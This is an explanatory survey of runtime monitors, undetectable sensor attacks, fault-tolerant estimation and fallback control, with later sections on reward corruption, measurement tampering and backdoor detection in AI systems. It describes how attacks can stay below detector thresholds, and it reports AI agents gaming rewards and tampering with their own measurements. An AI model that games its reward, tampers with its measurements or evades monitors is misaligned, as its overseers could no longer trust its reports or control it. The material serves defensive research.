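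A runtime monitor is a check, made during operation, that readings and actions still agree with the model. Pasqualetti and colleagues compare three types:

- A static monitor compares readings taken at the same moment.
- A dynamic monitor also knows how the system changes over time, so it can compare readings from different moments.
- An active monitor is a dynamic monitor that also adds test signals of its own.

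A water tank with one level sensor illustrates the difference. The tank has a base of 10 square metres. Two cubic metres of water flow in every minute and one flows out, so the level should rise by 10 centimetres a minute.

A static monitor is useless here, because any level between empty and full is possible at any given moment. With more sensors, it can check whether the readings are consistent with each other. Let C be the matrix that converts a state x into sensor readings Cx. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that a static monitor can miss corruption of k sensors if and only if some x makes exactly k entries of Cx nonzero. Two states that differ by such an x give different readings on only k sensors, so corrupting those sensors can make one state look like the other.

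A static monitor also can't detect any interference with the physical process. If half a cubic metre a minute leaks from the tank, the level sensor still reports the true level, and that level is possible. A dynamic monitor flags the leak because the level rises by 5 centimetres a minute instead of the expected 10.

The dynamic monitor still cannot detect two kinds of corruption. One is a constant error in the level reading, because the readings match those from a tank that started out fuller or emptier. The other is a leak combined with a reading error that exactly offsets the loss, because the readings match those from a tank with no leak.

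Control theorists call such hidden motion zero dynamics. The true state moves away from what the readings imply, but the difference has no effect on the readings because the corruption cancels it exactly. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that corruption escapes every dynamic monitor if and only if it produces motion of this kind. When each state variable has its own rate of change, given by a matrix A, undetectable corruption of k channels exists exactly when some number s and some nonzero x satisfy

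(nonzero entries of (sI − A)x) + (nonzero entries of Cx) = k,

where I is the identity matrix. Here x is the pattern of the hidden error and s is the rate at which it grows. The first count is the number of physical channels that must be disturbed to keep the error growing at that rate, and the second is the number of sensors that must be wrong to hide it. In the tank, A is 0 and C is 1. A constant error has s = 0, which gives a total of 0 + 1, so one corrupted channel is enough. A growing error has a nonzero s and needs two, one for the leak and one for the sensor.

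The stop-sign car has sensors for both distance and speed. If only the distance sensor is corrupted, a constant offset is the only error that a dynamic monitor cannot detect. An offset that grows by a metre every second makes the measured distance shrink at a rate that does not match the speedometer. The same kind of mismatch appears if only the speedometer is wrong.

Checking readings over time can therefore make up for having few sensors. *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2011) gives an example on a standard 14-node test model of a power grid. A static monitor can miss an attack that corrupts as few as four measurements. A dynamic monitor always detects it if at least one voltage angle or generator rotor angle is measured exactly, which assumes that one sensor is perfect.

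These results are for systems without noise. Noise makes detection harder, because an attacker can also hide small errors that look like ordinary noise.

### When hidden errors are harmful

Some undetectable errors do no harm. For example, an error in a car's dashboard clock doesn't affect whether the car stops in time. Sun, Cho and Hwang (2022), in *On Attack Detection and Identification for the Cyber-Physical System*, therefore define detectability by the damage done. They call a type of attack detectable if there are positive numbers δ and ε such that any attack of that type that moves the safety-critical quantities by at least δ also changes the readings by at least ε. A type of attack can therefore be detectable even if harmless attacks of that type stay hidden.

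How far a hidden error can grow depends on the system. Suppose a quantity doubles every second and has a single sensor. If its true value starts at 1 but the readings match a starting value of 2, the gap is 1 at first, 2 after one second and 1,024 after ten. The error stays hidden because an uncorrupted sensor would give the same readings if the quantity had really started at 2. If the quantity halved every second instead, the gap would soon become negligible. Hidden errors are therefore most dangerous in systems that need constant correction to stay stable, such as a Segway or a drone.

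### Why test signals do not always help

An engineer might test a suspect distance sensor by tapping the brakes to see whether the reading changes. A stuck sensor would fail this test because its reading would stay the same. But the test can't distinguish between the two cars in the earlier example. If both brake at 2 metres per second squared for one second, each covers one metre less than it would have without braking, and both sensors report the same change.

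Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that this holds for every linear system. Because effects add up, a test signal contributes the same amount to the corrupted readings as to the uncorrupted readings they imitate, so if the two matched before the test, they still match afterwards. An attacker who knows everything else doesn't need to know the test signal.

Test signals help against attackers with less knowledge or skill. In a replay attack, for example, the controller receives a recording of earlier, normal readings. The recording contains no response to a new test signal, so an active monitor can detect the attack. Pasqualetti and colleagues conclude that replay attacks are not the worst case.

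Engineers can also try to keep the attacker's knowledge incomplete. Sun and colleagues describe two families of methods for this, watermarking (which marks sensor signals) and moving-target methods. Both add artificial uncertainty, so an attacker lacks the information needed to stay hidden. Sun and colleagues say these methods still lack extensive theoretical analysis. They also argue that the methods work only if the attacker doesn't know they are in use, which eavesdropping could reveal.

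Relying on a secret of this kind means making an assumption about a person, which is harder to check than an assumption about a sensor. But the all-knowing attacker is a deliberately pessimistic model, so a theorem that such an attacker can stay hidden doesn't mean that an ordinary attacker or a random fault is likely to.

### Detecting an error and finding its source

A monitor that detects corruption may still be unable to tell which sensor is wrong. If two thermometers in the same room read 20 and 25 degrees, at least one is wrong, but the readings don't show which.

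Pasqualetti and colleagues call corruption unidentifiable if a different set of corrupted channels, no larger than the true one, could have produced the same readings. They prove that corruption of k channels can be unidentifiable exactly when corruption of at most 2k channels can be undetectable. One wrong thermometer (k = 1) is unidentifiable because two wrong thermometers can agree with each other, which makes the error undetectable.

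In the general case, suppose that two corruptions, each affecting a different set of k channels, give the same readings. Subtracting one from the other gives an undetectable corruption of at most 2k channels. Conversely, any undetectable corruption of 2k channels can be split into two corruptions of k channels that each explain the same readings.

Checking a real system for this weakness can take a long time. To confirm that any three corrupted channels out of 20 can be identified, an engineer may have to examine all 38,760 sets of six channels.

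### How many sensors can outvote a faulty one

The simplest way to find a faulty sensor is to add more sensors that measure the same thing. If three distance sensors report 50, 50 and 55 metres and at most one is wrong, the distance is 50 metres. But if the true distance is 50 metres and two sensors report 55, a majority vote gives the wrong answer.

The following table shows how many corrupted sensors a system can cope with, if all its sensors measure the same quantity without noise.

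| Sensors | Wrong sensors it can always detect | Wrong sensors it can always correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

A system can detect corruption if just one correct sensor's reading differs from the rest, but to correct the error it needs a majority of correct sensors. If q sensors are wrong, it therefore needs at least 2q + 1 in total.

Most machines have sensors that measure different things. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, extend the voting rule to linear systems with such sensors. Recovering the true state of a system when some of its sensors are corrupted is called secure state estimation. They allow corrupted readings to take any value, but assume that the same sensors stay corrupted throughout. The software can then recover the true state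 despite q corrupted sensors if and only if any two different states would eventually produce different readings on more than 2q sensors.

The proof resembles the argument about thermometers. If two states produce different readings on only 2q sensors, we can divide those sensors into two groups of q. Corrupting one group in the first state can give the same readings as corrupting the other group in the second state, so no algorithm can determine which state is the true one. In a system with n state variables, readings after the first n rounds add no information.

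A car approaching a stop sign with three distance sensors and one speedometer can therefore correct one wrong sensor. Two cars at the same speed but different distances from the sign give different readings on all three distance sensors, and three is more than 2 × 1. A car with two distance sensors and two speedometers also has four sensors, but it can't correct any wrong ones because the same difference in distance shows on only two sensors.

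Fawzi and colleagues prove that the number of correctable sensors is always less than half the total. They also prove that almost every linear system reaches the maximum, which is one for four sensors and two for five. "Almost every" means that a system with randomly chosen numbers would have no chance of being an exception. But the numbers that describe real machines are not random. The car with two speedometers is an exception because a speedometer's response to position is exactly zero. Engineers should therefore check the condition for their own system rather than rely on the number of sensors.

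Feedback can sometimes remove such an exception. Fawzi and colleagues consider a system in which a local controller reads the sensors over a secure wire and a separate supervisor receives the readings over a vulnerable network. If the local controller makes the car's speed depend on its distance from the sign, the speedometer readings also carry information about distance. They show that a suitable controller can usually bring the supervisor up to the maximum without making control worse. The local controller still needs uncorrupted readings.

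Even when recovery is possible in principle, the calculation may be too slow. The best method finds the state that requires the fewest sensors to be wrong, but this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. Working out how many wrong sensors a system can tolerate is also hard. The direct method may have to check every subset of the sensors, and 20 sensors have more than a million subsets.

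Fawzi and colleagues therefore propose a faster method that minimises the total size of the disagreements instead of their number. This method can fail where counting works. Suppose a quantity is 10, two sensors report it directly, and a third reports three times its value. The third sensor should read 30, but it is faulty and reads 60. A value of 10 contradicts one sensor and a value of 20 contradicts two, so counting gives the right answer. But the disagreements add up to 30 for a value of 10 and only 20 for a value of 20, so the faster method gives 20.

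Rescaling the last sensor would solve this case. In general, the faster method needs a stronger condition. For any group of q sensors, every difference between states must affect the readings of the other sensors more than the readings of that group.

### Sensors that fail together

All these results assume a limit on how many sensors are wrong at once. Engineers often justify the limit by treating failures as independent. If each of three sensors is wrong on one trip in 1,000 and the failures are independent, two or more will be wrong on about three trips in a million.

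Now suppose a shared cause, such as ice or a software bug, makes all three sensors wrong in the same way on one trip in 100,000. This adds ten bad trips per million, more than three times as many as independent failures cause. With five sensors, independent failures would outvote the correct sensors on only about one trip in 100 million, but the shared cause would still produce ten bad trips per million.

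Sun and colleagues warn against adding sensors blindly, because similar sensors may be vulnerable to the same attack and an extra one may add only cost and complexity. The A330's two neighbouring angle-of-attack sensors posed the same kind of risk. A camera and a radar are less likely than two cameras to fail for the same reason, although a map error or a bug in the software that combines their data could still affect both.

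### Missed corruption and false alarms

Real readings are noisy and never match the model exactly, so a monitor has to ignore some disagreement. Ignoring more of it reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more faults.

Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, analyse this choice for two common detectors. Both use a Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts the next reading from a model and then corrects its estimate when the reading arrives. The difference between the actual and predicted readings is the residual. With one sensor, the detectors measure its size by

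z = (residual / σ)²,

where σ is the residual's standard deviation in normal operation.

The chi-squared detector raises an alarm whenever z exceeds a threshold α. The false-alarm rate that the operators will accept determines α. Suppose σ is 1 metre and the sensor gives ten readings a second. If the operators accept false alarms on 1% of normal readings, the detector reacts to residuals above about 2.6 metres, but it raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average. If they accept only one false alarm a day, it reacts only to residuals above about 4.9 metres.

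The other detector, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), adds up evidence over time. After each reading it calculates

S = max(0, previous S + z − b)

and raises an alarm if S exceeds a threshold τ. In normal operation, z averages 1 for a single sensor. Murguia and Ruths prove that the bias b must be larger than the number of sensors, or S may keep growing even without a fault.

CUSUM is better at finding small errors that last. Suppose b is 1.5 and a fault shifts the residual by one standard deviation and keeps it there. The average of z rises from 1 to 2, so S rises by 0.5 per reading instead of falling by 0.5. With a threshold of 40, the alarm comes after about 80 readings, or eight seconds. By a rough calculation, this threshold causes no more than about one false alarm a day. The chi-squared detector, set to give one false alarm a day, would take about half an hour on average to notice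 the same fault.

An attacker who knows the detector's settings can stay below either threshold. Murguia and Ruths ask how much damage is then possible, and assume that the attacker controls every sensor. For a chi-squared detector with one sensor and one state variable, the part of the estimation error due to the attack can't exceed

√α × Lσ / (1 − F).

L is the fraction of each residual that the filter adds to its estimate, and F is the fraction of an existing error that carries over to the next step if nothing corrects it. If F is 0.9, L is 0.5 and σ is 1 metre, the limit on hidden error is about 13 metres with a 1% false-alarm rate. Lowering the false-alarm rate to one a day raises the limit to about 24 metres.

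This formula applies only when F is less than 1. If errors don't fade by themselves, the hidden error can grow without limit while every residual stays below the threshold. A vehicle's position is an example, because the laws of motion don't correct a wrong estimate of it.

CUSUM also limits the damage but doesn't eliminate it. It will eventually raise an alarm unless z averages no more than b. With b = 1.5, a constant residual of up to about 1.2 metres can go undetected, compared with 4.9 metres for the chi-squared detector that raises one false alarm a day.

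Researchers have recently tried to limit the harm from attacks that escape detection. Huisman, Lefeber and colleagues (2025), in *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, assume that normal disturbances have known limits. Their detector raises an alarm only when the residual exceeds the largest value these disturbances could cause. If the limits are correct, it never gives a false alarm, but it misses any attack that keeps the residual at or below that value.

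Huisman and colleagues require that the sensors outside the attacker's control reveal every motion that doesn't die out by itself. If they do, and the system uses a suitable filter, the hidden estimation error stays bounded. This condition limits which sensors an attacker may control, much as the voting rule limits how many.

They also redesign the controller. The same control behaviour can often be programmed in several ways that give identical results when readings are perfect but respond differently to false ones. Their method searches for the version in which a hidden attacker can drive the system into the smallest set of states. Unlike a more sensitive detector, this redesign leaves normal performance unchanged and adds no false alarms. They demonstrate it in a simulation of four connected water tanks.

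An alarm from a residual detector means only that the readings and the model disagree. Either the sensor is wrong or the world has changed. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) separates these two cases with a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which others. Suppose an engine's temperature affects the pressure in its cooling system. A faulty sensor can make the temperature reading jump without changing the pressure, whereas a hotter engine raises both. If no measured variable depends on the temperature, the readings may fit both explanations equally well.

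### Corrupted rewards

A learning agent's reward signal can also be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that learned to get a high score in a boat-racing game by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race. The score was supposed to measure progress in the race, but the agent could raise it without making progress.

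Everitt and colleagues model this problem as an MDP with a true reward, which is what the designers want, and an observed reward, which is what the agent receives. In each state, a corruption function maps the true reward to the observed one. They measure failure by regret, the difference between the true reward an agent earns and the most it could have earned if it had known which world it was in.

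"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves a no-free-lunch theorem: if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, no agent can do well in all cases. Any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. If a state has true reward r in the first world, it has 1 − r in the mirror world, and the corruption differs so that the observed rewards are the same. The agent can't tell the worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both.

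For example, suppose over 100 steps the best policy in the first world earns 90 and the worst earns 10. An agent that earns 70 there has a regret of 20. In the mirror world it earns 30, while the best policy earns 90, so its regret is 60. The two regrets add up to 80 whatever the agent earns, which is the regret of the worst policy, so at least one is 40 or more.

The argument about the two cars also applies to rewards. Everitt and colleagues describe a house robot that gets the maximum reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. The robot might suspect that the shower reward is false. But without more information, it can't rule out that the shower reward is true and the reward for baking cakes is false.

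The theorem allows any kind of corruption, and Everitt and colleagues say the result isn't surprising. Their next result is more troubling because it holds even when at most two states are corrupt. They consider an agent that starts with a probability for each possible world and treats observed rewards only as evidence of the true reward, which it tries to maximise. They construct a set of worlds, all easy to move around in and full of rewarding states, in which this agent still does almost as badly as possible. With ten states that might be corrupt, its worst-case loss approaches 0.9 per step, where the maximum reward is 1.

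The agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state. If the reward reading in a corrupt state is too high, nothing the agent observes elsewhere contradicts it, and more visits give the same false value.

### Information from other states

The agent can avoid this problem if it can learn about a state's reward without being in that state, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback. For example, a person might review a recording of the robot in the shower after the robot has left, or the robot might learn from stories that describe what people value.

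An example with two states, at most one of which is corrupt, illustrates the difference between ordinary reinforcement learning and decoupled feedback. Each reward is either 0 or 1. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a reward of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, so the true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. With decoupled feedback, the agent receives reports about both states from each of them. If both sets of reports give 0 and 1, the agent knows those are the true rewards, because any other answer would require both states to be corrupt.

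In general, an agent that can reach every state can learn all the true rewards if, for each state, at least one of two conditions holds:

- The agent can observe the state's reward from a place that is known to be free of corruption.
- The agent can observe it from more than 2q places, where at most q places are corrupt.

The second condition is again a majority vote, and it fails for the same reason as sensor voting. If the agent receives the same false report from every state, it can't tell this world from an uncorrupted one. A biased human reviewer could have this effect, because the reviewer would have the same bias in every state. Everitt and colleagues say that such errors probably need different assumptions from sensor faults.

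They also consider having the agent pick at random from states with high observed rewards, which doesn't require it to identify the corrupt ones. If five of 100 such states are corrupt, the agent has a 5% chance of choosing a corrupt one. An agent that always chooses the state with the highest observed reward will go straight to a corrupt state whose observed reward is the maximum. Random choice works only if genuine high-reward states are much more common than corrupt ones.

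### Measurement tampering

Some corruption comes from the system being evaluated. In measurement tampering, an AI system interferes with the measurements to make its results look good instead of achieving good results. For example, a cleaning robot might cover its dirt sensor.

A benchmark for this problem is a test set in which researchers know which measurements are false. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) recommends developing better benchmarks and detection techniques, and running experiments in which researchers train an AI system to act and then directly measure whether it succeeded. The paper notes that researchers can do much of this work with current AI systems.

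If false measurements look exactly like true ones, a detector needs another source of information, such as the AI system's internal computation. Mechanistic anomaly detection compares the activity inside a neural network with its activity on trusted cases and flags large differences. This could reveal tampering if the network uses a different internal process when it tampers with a measurement.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many detectors of this type on language models deliberately trained to have quirks. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases very well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the methods may be useful when little is at stake, but high-stakes uses probably require progress in both detection and evaluation.

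*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports better results with a method that estimates how far trusted examples account for the network's behaviour on a new input, instead of comparing internal activity directly. In the paper's analysis, some changes to a network's parameters strongly affect its output on anomalous inputs but barely affect its normal behaviour. This may explain why the method works, because it suggests that the anomalous output depends on something the trusted examples don't use.

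The main tests used backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. On language models, the method had an AUROC above 0.98 for every type of backdoor tested. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random anomalous case as more suspicious than a random normal one. The method also worked on networks altered to make their internal activity look normal, a change that defeated earlier detectors.

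These results are encouraging, but backdoors differ from tampering. A backdoor trigger is either in the input or not, while an AI system might tamper with a measurement using the same skills it uses for legitimate work. The paper offers preliminary evidence that the method also finds other anomalies, such as unusual or manipulated images, but its main evidence is about backdoors.

A detector with a high score can also raise many false alarms. One with an AUROC of about 0.99 might catch 95% of tampered cases and wrongly flag 5% of normal ones. If one case in 1,000 involves tampering, the detector will raise about 51 alarms per 1,000 cases, and only about one will be genuine.

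## What can a system do once it distrusts its sensors?

An alarm helps only if it comes while the system still has a safe action to take. If a controller has a safety proof, engineers can use the proof to build the check that raises the alarm and to decide which responses are acceptable.

### Turning a safety proof into a runtime monitor

Mitsch and Platzer build a runtime monitor from the model that the safety proof covers. After each control cycle, the monitor checks whether at least one run of the model leads from the previous values of position, speed and other quantities to the new ones. If none does, it raises an alarm.

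Searching through runs of the model would take too long in a moving car, so the theorem prover KeYmaera X derives a formula in advance that the car can check quickly. It starts with the statement that one cycle of the model can produce the new values, then eliminates the program and its differential equations until only arithmetic and comparisons remain. Each step is proved, so values that satisfy the final formula must fit some run of the model. If the equations have no simple solution, the formula instead checks that the motion stayed within the limits that the safety proof relied on.

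For the stop-sign car, this formula requires that the controller chose to brake, or to accelerate when the inequality allowed it. The new speed and position must also be what that choice produces in the elapsed time, which can't exceed ε. For example, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared from 20 metres per second should be travelling at 17.5 after half a second. If its speed is 18.75 instead, no run of the model fits and the monitor raises an alarm.

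Every cycle of the model preserves the invariant, so a car that starts with room to stop still has it as long as the car passes every check, but nothing guarantees that it will pass the next one.

### Bad commands and bad physics

Suppose a learning agent drives the car and issues a command to accelerate when the sign is 50 metres away and the rule requires 54.35. The monitor can check the command before it reaches the engine, and a fallback controller can brake instead. Mitsch and Platzer define a fallback controller as any program that chooses only actions the verified controller could have chosen. They prove that the invariant still holds if the fallback replaces a bad command before that command takes effect.

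Their second recoverability theorem, which covers departures from the modelled physics, is weaker in practice. It guarantees that the invariant survives if the fallback takes over in the last state that passed the check and the physics then follows the model. But the monitor can detect such a departure only from its effects, and by then the system has already left that state.

Suppose the car is 40 metres from the sign at 20 metres per second, which is exactly enough room to stop on a dry road, but ice halves its braking. Half a second later it is travelling at 18.75 metres per second with 30.3 metres left. The monitor correctly raises an alarm, but the car now needs 35.2 metres to stop even if the rest of the road is dry, so it will pass the sign by at least 4.8 metres. Switching to the fallback controller doesn't help, because it can only brake and the car is already braking.

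Designers can prepare for limited disturbances by including them in the model. If braking may vary between 4.5 and 5.5 metres per second squared, the monitor accepts any speed from 17.25 to 17.75 after half a second of braking. The safety proof must then cover the whole range, so the car has to start braking at least 44.4 metres from the sign instead of 40.

### Monitoring with imprecise sensors

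A real monitor has only sensor readings, which Mitsch and Platzer assume are within Δ of the true values. The monitor checks whether the model could have moved from some value within Δ of the first reading to some value within Δ of the second.

A passed check shows that one explanation exists, but the true values may differ from those in the explanation. The safety proof must therefore show that the controller maintains the invariant for every value within Δ of the reading.

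A monitor that compares only two readings at a time can miss slow drift. In one of Mitsch and Platzer's examples, an aircraft measures another aircraft's speed with an error of at most 0.1. The speed should stay at 0.5. Two readings of the same speed can differ by 0.2, so the monitor accepts any change up to that size. When the true speed starts to drift, the monitor accepts the first two steps and raises an alarm at the third, when the change between two readings exceeds 0.2. By their general bound, the true speed could drift by as much as 2.2 over ten steps without an alarm.

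Their solution is to keep a running estimate that combines all the readings so far. Suppose the readings are 0.45, 0.58 and 0.66. The first puts the speed between 0.35 and 0.55, and the second puts it between 0.48 and 0.68, so together they leave 0.48 to 0.55. The third puts it at 0.56 or higher, which is outside that range. This monitor therefore raises an alarm, although no two successive readings differ by more than 0.2.

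Imprecise sensors also make monitors more complicated. For a robot that avoids obstacles, the monitor's formula has 275 operators when the model includes imprecise motors and 10,980 when it includes imprecise sensors, though a simplification step ran out of time in the second case. Producing the larger formula took about half an hour, but the robot only has to evaluate it. In simulations of a water tank with imprecise sensors, 6% of the steps that the monitor passed should have raised an alarm, and 7% of the normal steps raised false alarms. With exact sensors, the monitors classified every simulated step correctly.

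These theorems assume that no sensor's error exceeds its stated bound. Mitsch and Platzer rely on sensor fusion, software that combines readings from several sensors, to detect faults and correct outliers. Their monitor can therefore reveal an icy road, but it would miss the constant 5-metre offset, which no monitor can detect from the car's readings alone.

### Fallback controllers need information too

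Braking is an unusually convenient fallback because the stop-sign car can do it without any sensor readings. In Mitsch and Platzer's main example, an aircraft avoids another by flying straight or entering a circular holding pattern. Each manoeuvre is allowed only if an inequality about the other aircraft's relative position and heading is true. A pilot who has lost track of the other aircraft can't tell whether circling will prevent a collision or cause one. Stopping isn't always safe either, since a drone can't switch off its motors in mid-air and a car may stop on a level crossing.

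Methods that guarantee a safe fallback still require some reliable information. The backup controller in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* uses an estimate with a bounded error, and an alarm may mean the error has exceeded that bound. In *Policy Library CBF* (2026), a robot constructs a set of safe states from each sensor update, and the analysis assumes that this set is correct.

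*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a controller that prepares for a fault before it happens. The controller uses model predictive control (MPC), which means it repeatedly plans a short way ahead. While the estimation error stays within a stated set, it changes its normal plan only as much as needed to ensure that some fallback can always reach a recovery set within a fixed number of steps. A drone, for example, might fly only where it could still reach a landing site.

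A system can also act safely without knowing which sensor is wrong. If two distance sensors report 50 and 55 metres and at most one is wrong, the stop-sign car can brake as if the sign were 50 metres away.

*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) applies the set-based approach to linear systems with a limited number of corrupted sensors, and looks for an action that is safe in every state that is plausible given the readings. If the uncorrupted sensors might not determine some safety-critical quantity, an unsafe state always remains plausible and no such guarantee is possible. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) avoids constructing the set of plausible states. This saves computing time, but the safety filter then changes the ordinary controller's action more.

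A system that distrusts its sensors can end up never doing its job. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) analyses this problem for learned controllers in mobile phone networks. Its monitor calculates the worst safety value among all states consistent with the readings and switches to a fallback if that value exceeds a threshold. As long as the attack and the noise stay within their assumed limits, the true state is one of these states, so the monitor can't miss a dangerous state. But if the readings are consistent with too many states, the worst value always exceeds the threshold and the system stays in fallback permanently.

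The stop-sign car shows both outcomes. If the plausible distances never differ by more than 5 metres, the car is always allowed to accelerate when the sign is at least 59.35 metres away. If an attacker may control its only distance sensor, every distance is plausible, including zero, so the car is never allowed to accelerate.

### Eyes-closed safety kernels

*Eyes-Closed Safety Kernels* (Laine, Chiu and Tomlin, 2020) considers a car that loses sight of an obstacle, such as a cat. A car that expects to keep seeing the cat can plan to drive through a place where the cat might go, because it can change course if the cat goes there. The plan becomes unsafe if the camera fails partway through. The eyes-closed safety kernel is the set of combined states of car and obstacle from which the car can avoid a collision even if it never sees the obstacle again.

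For example, suppose a cat 2 metres from the car's path can run straight across at 3 metres per second. It could reach the path in two thirds of a second. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 13.3 metres in that time and needs 40 metres to stop. If we ignore the sizes of the car and cat, a car that can only brake or keep its speed is inside the kernel if it is less than 13.3 metres or at least 40 metres from the crossing point. Between those distances, it can neither pass before the cat arrives nor stop in time.

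Laine and colleagues define the kernel with a game. A function d measures how far the car and obstacle are from an unsafe configuration, and is negative if they have collided. The car commits to a plan, then the obstacle chooses its movements with full knowledge of that plan. The value of the game is

V = max over the car's plans of (min over the obstacle's movements of (the smallest d at any time)).

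The kernel contains the states where V is at least zero. The car has to choose its plan first because it can't react to movements it doesn't see. The obstacle need not be hostile, but a plan that works against its worst movements works against all the others.

Comparing every plan with every movement would be impractical. Because the car and the obstacle move independently, Laine and colleagues can split the problem into two computations:

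1. Starting from the obstacle's last known position, the software calculates everywhere it could be at each later time.
2. Working backwards in time, the software finds all the starting states from which the car can avoid those places throughout.

Each computation solves a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, a partial differential equation whose solution gives the best achievable value for every state at once.

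In their example, the car has a top speed of 4 and can turn at up to 1 radian per second, while the obstacle's limits are 3 and 0.75. They calculate five seconds ahead, by which time the set has almost stopped changing. The car can escape unless it has already collided or is heading towards the obstacle and too close to turn away. It can escape even from inside the area the obstacle could reach in five seconds, because it can leave before the obstacle gets there.

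This result depends on the car being faster than the obstacle. The model also lets the car change speed instantly, so it leaves out the braking distance that matters for the stop-sign car. A more realistic model would need more variables, and the computation grows exponentially with their number. Laine and colleagues reduce the six variables in their example to three by using relative positions. With 100 grid points per variable, this reduces the grid from a trillion points to a million. The grid also introduces small errors that a safety argument has to account for.

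During normal driving, any controller can operate the car as long as the car stays inside the kernel. If the car loses sight of the obstacle, it switches to the control stored in the precomputed table, which takes milliseconds to look up. It can resume normal driving when it sees the obstacle again. The method can also cover obstacles the car has never seen, by assuming they could start anywhere beyond its sensors' range.

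The guarantee assumes that the car always knows its own state and detects the loss of observation immediately. If detection takes two seconds, an obstacle moving at three units per second may already be six units from its last correctly measured position. If the sensor reports a false position without triggering an alarm, the car never switches to the safe control. Laine and colleagues acknowledge that detecting perception failures is very difficult in practice, and leave this problem to other methods.

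### A limited number of missing readings

Missing readings are easier to handle than false ones because the software can detect when a reading fails to arrive. The stop-sign car could brake whenever that happens. This would be safe no matter how many readings were missing, but the car might stop far from the sign.

For the vehicle to keep driving through short gaps, its designers need to assume a limit on missing readings, such as at most k in any m consecutive readings. Yang and Ozay's proof, mentioned earlier, assumes such a limit. Suppose readings are due every tenth of a second and at most four in any 20 are missing. Even if those four are consecutive, the vehicle waits only half a second between readings, so the stop-sign theorem still applies with ε = 0.5. However, the rule requires a larger distance when decisions are half a second apart.

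A limit of four losses in a row would give the same result here, but it would also allow a sensor to lose four of every five readings indefinitely. The limit of four in any 20 prevents this, which matters if the car's position estimate gets worse during each gap and needs several readings to recover.

If packet losses are random, a gap of any length is possible, so designers can only bound the probability of a long one. *Safe Packetized Control for Stochastic Constrained Networked Systems* (2026) considers a controller that plans several actions ahead to cope with lost data packets. The paper gives an upper bound on the probability of losing h packets in a row during the mission, which designers can use to decide how far ahead the controller should plan.

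A simple version of the bound multiplies the number of packets by the probability of losing h in a row. If a system sends ten packets a second for an hour and loses 10% of them independently, the probability of losing ten in a row at any point in that hour is less than four in a million. For five in a row, the bound is 36%. Neither figure applies if losses come in bursts, as they do when a vehicle enters a tunnel or someone jams the signal.

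*Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Networked Systems under Communication Constraints* (2025) replaces each missing state with a prediction from the model. It then calculates a lower bound on the probability of staying safe despite random losses and a fixed delay.

### Verifying before an irreversible action

Verifying everything before each action would slow a robot down, and some mistakes only waste time. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, therefore require verification only before actions the robot can't undo. They study a rover that maintains an uncrewed base near the Moon's south pole. A foundation model, a large AI model trained for general use, plans the rover's work, but nobody can verify those plans before the mission.

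In one mission, a power unit has failed and the spare module listed in the inventory turns out to be unusable. The only working modules are in units that are still switched on. Removing a module permanently damages its connector, so the rover needs permission from Earth. A reply takes about 308.5 seconds, and Earth will soon set.

The system separates trusted knowledge, such as surveyed locations and routes, from records that may be wrong, such as the inventory. Its knowledge state lists each relevant fact as true, false or undecided, and only trusted knowledge and physical measurements can change an entry. The planner can use the records as guesses, but neither the records nor the planner's own claims count as knowledge. If a measurement after an action is inconclusive, the affected fact becomes undecided again.

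An action is irreversible if the rover has no sequence of reversible actions that would undo it. The two irreversible actions in this system are removing a module from a unit that is switched on and handing over cargo that then locks into place. The rover may perform a reversible action unless it knows that a precondition is false. Before an irreversible action, it must know that every precondition is true, and the software finds the quickest set of measurements that can establish this.

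Huang and colleagues prove that if all conclusive measurements are correct, the rover never performs an irreversible action with a false precondition. The knowledge state starts with true facts and changes only through correct measurements, so its entries stay true. The planner can't edit these entries, so the theorem holds for any planner, even if every record is false.

If the rover can't get the information it needs in time, it stops in what Huang and colleagues call a certified hold. In one run, the planner generated a request for permission at 723.5 seconds, but the request had to start by 616.5 seconds for the reply to arrive before Earth set, so the rover stopped without sending it.

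They compared their rule, asymmetric knowledge-level replanning (AKR), with two rules based on earlier planners. The table covers 21,000 trials of each rule, all with error-free observations. The times come from a separate physics simulation of the rover, and each is measured relative to the fastest successful run on the same mission.

| Rule | Before a reversible action | Before an irreversible action | Trials with a hazardous action | Median relative time |
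|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-replanner | Verify everything | Verify everything | 0 | 1.50 |
| FF-Replan | Act unless a precondition is known to be false | Act unless a precondition is known to be false | About 7% | 1.13 |
| AKR | Act unless a precondition is known to be false | Verify everything | 0 | 1.10 |

The theorem predicts the zeros for AKR and K-replanner, so the trials mainly check that the software implements the rule correctly. The FF-Replan result shows why the rule matters. In another test, where the rover needed permission from Earth, FF-Replan removed the module before the reply arrived in 27,999 of 28,000 trials, while AKR never did so.

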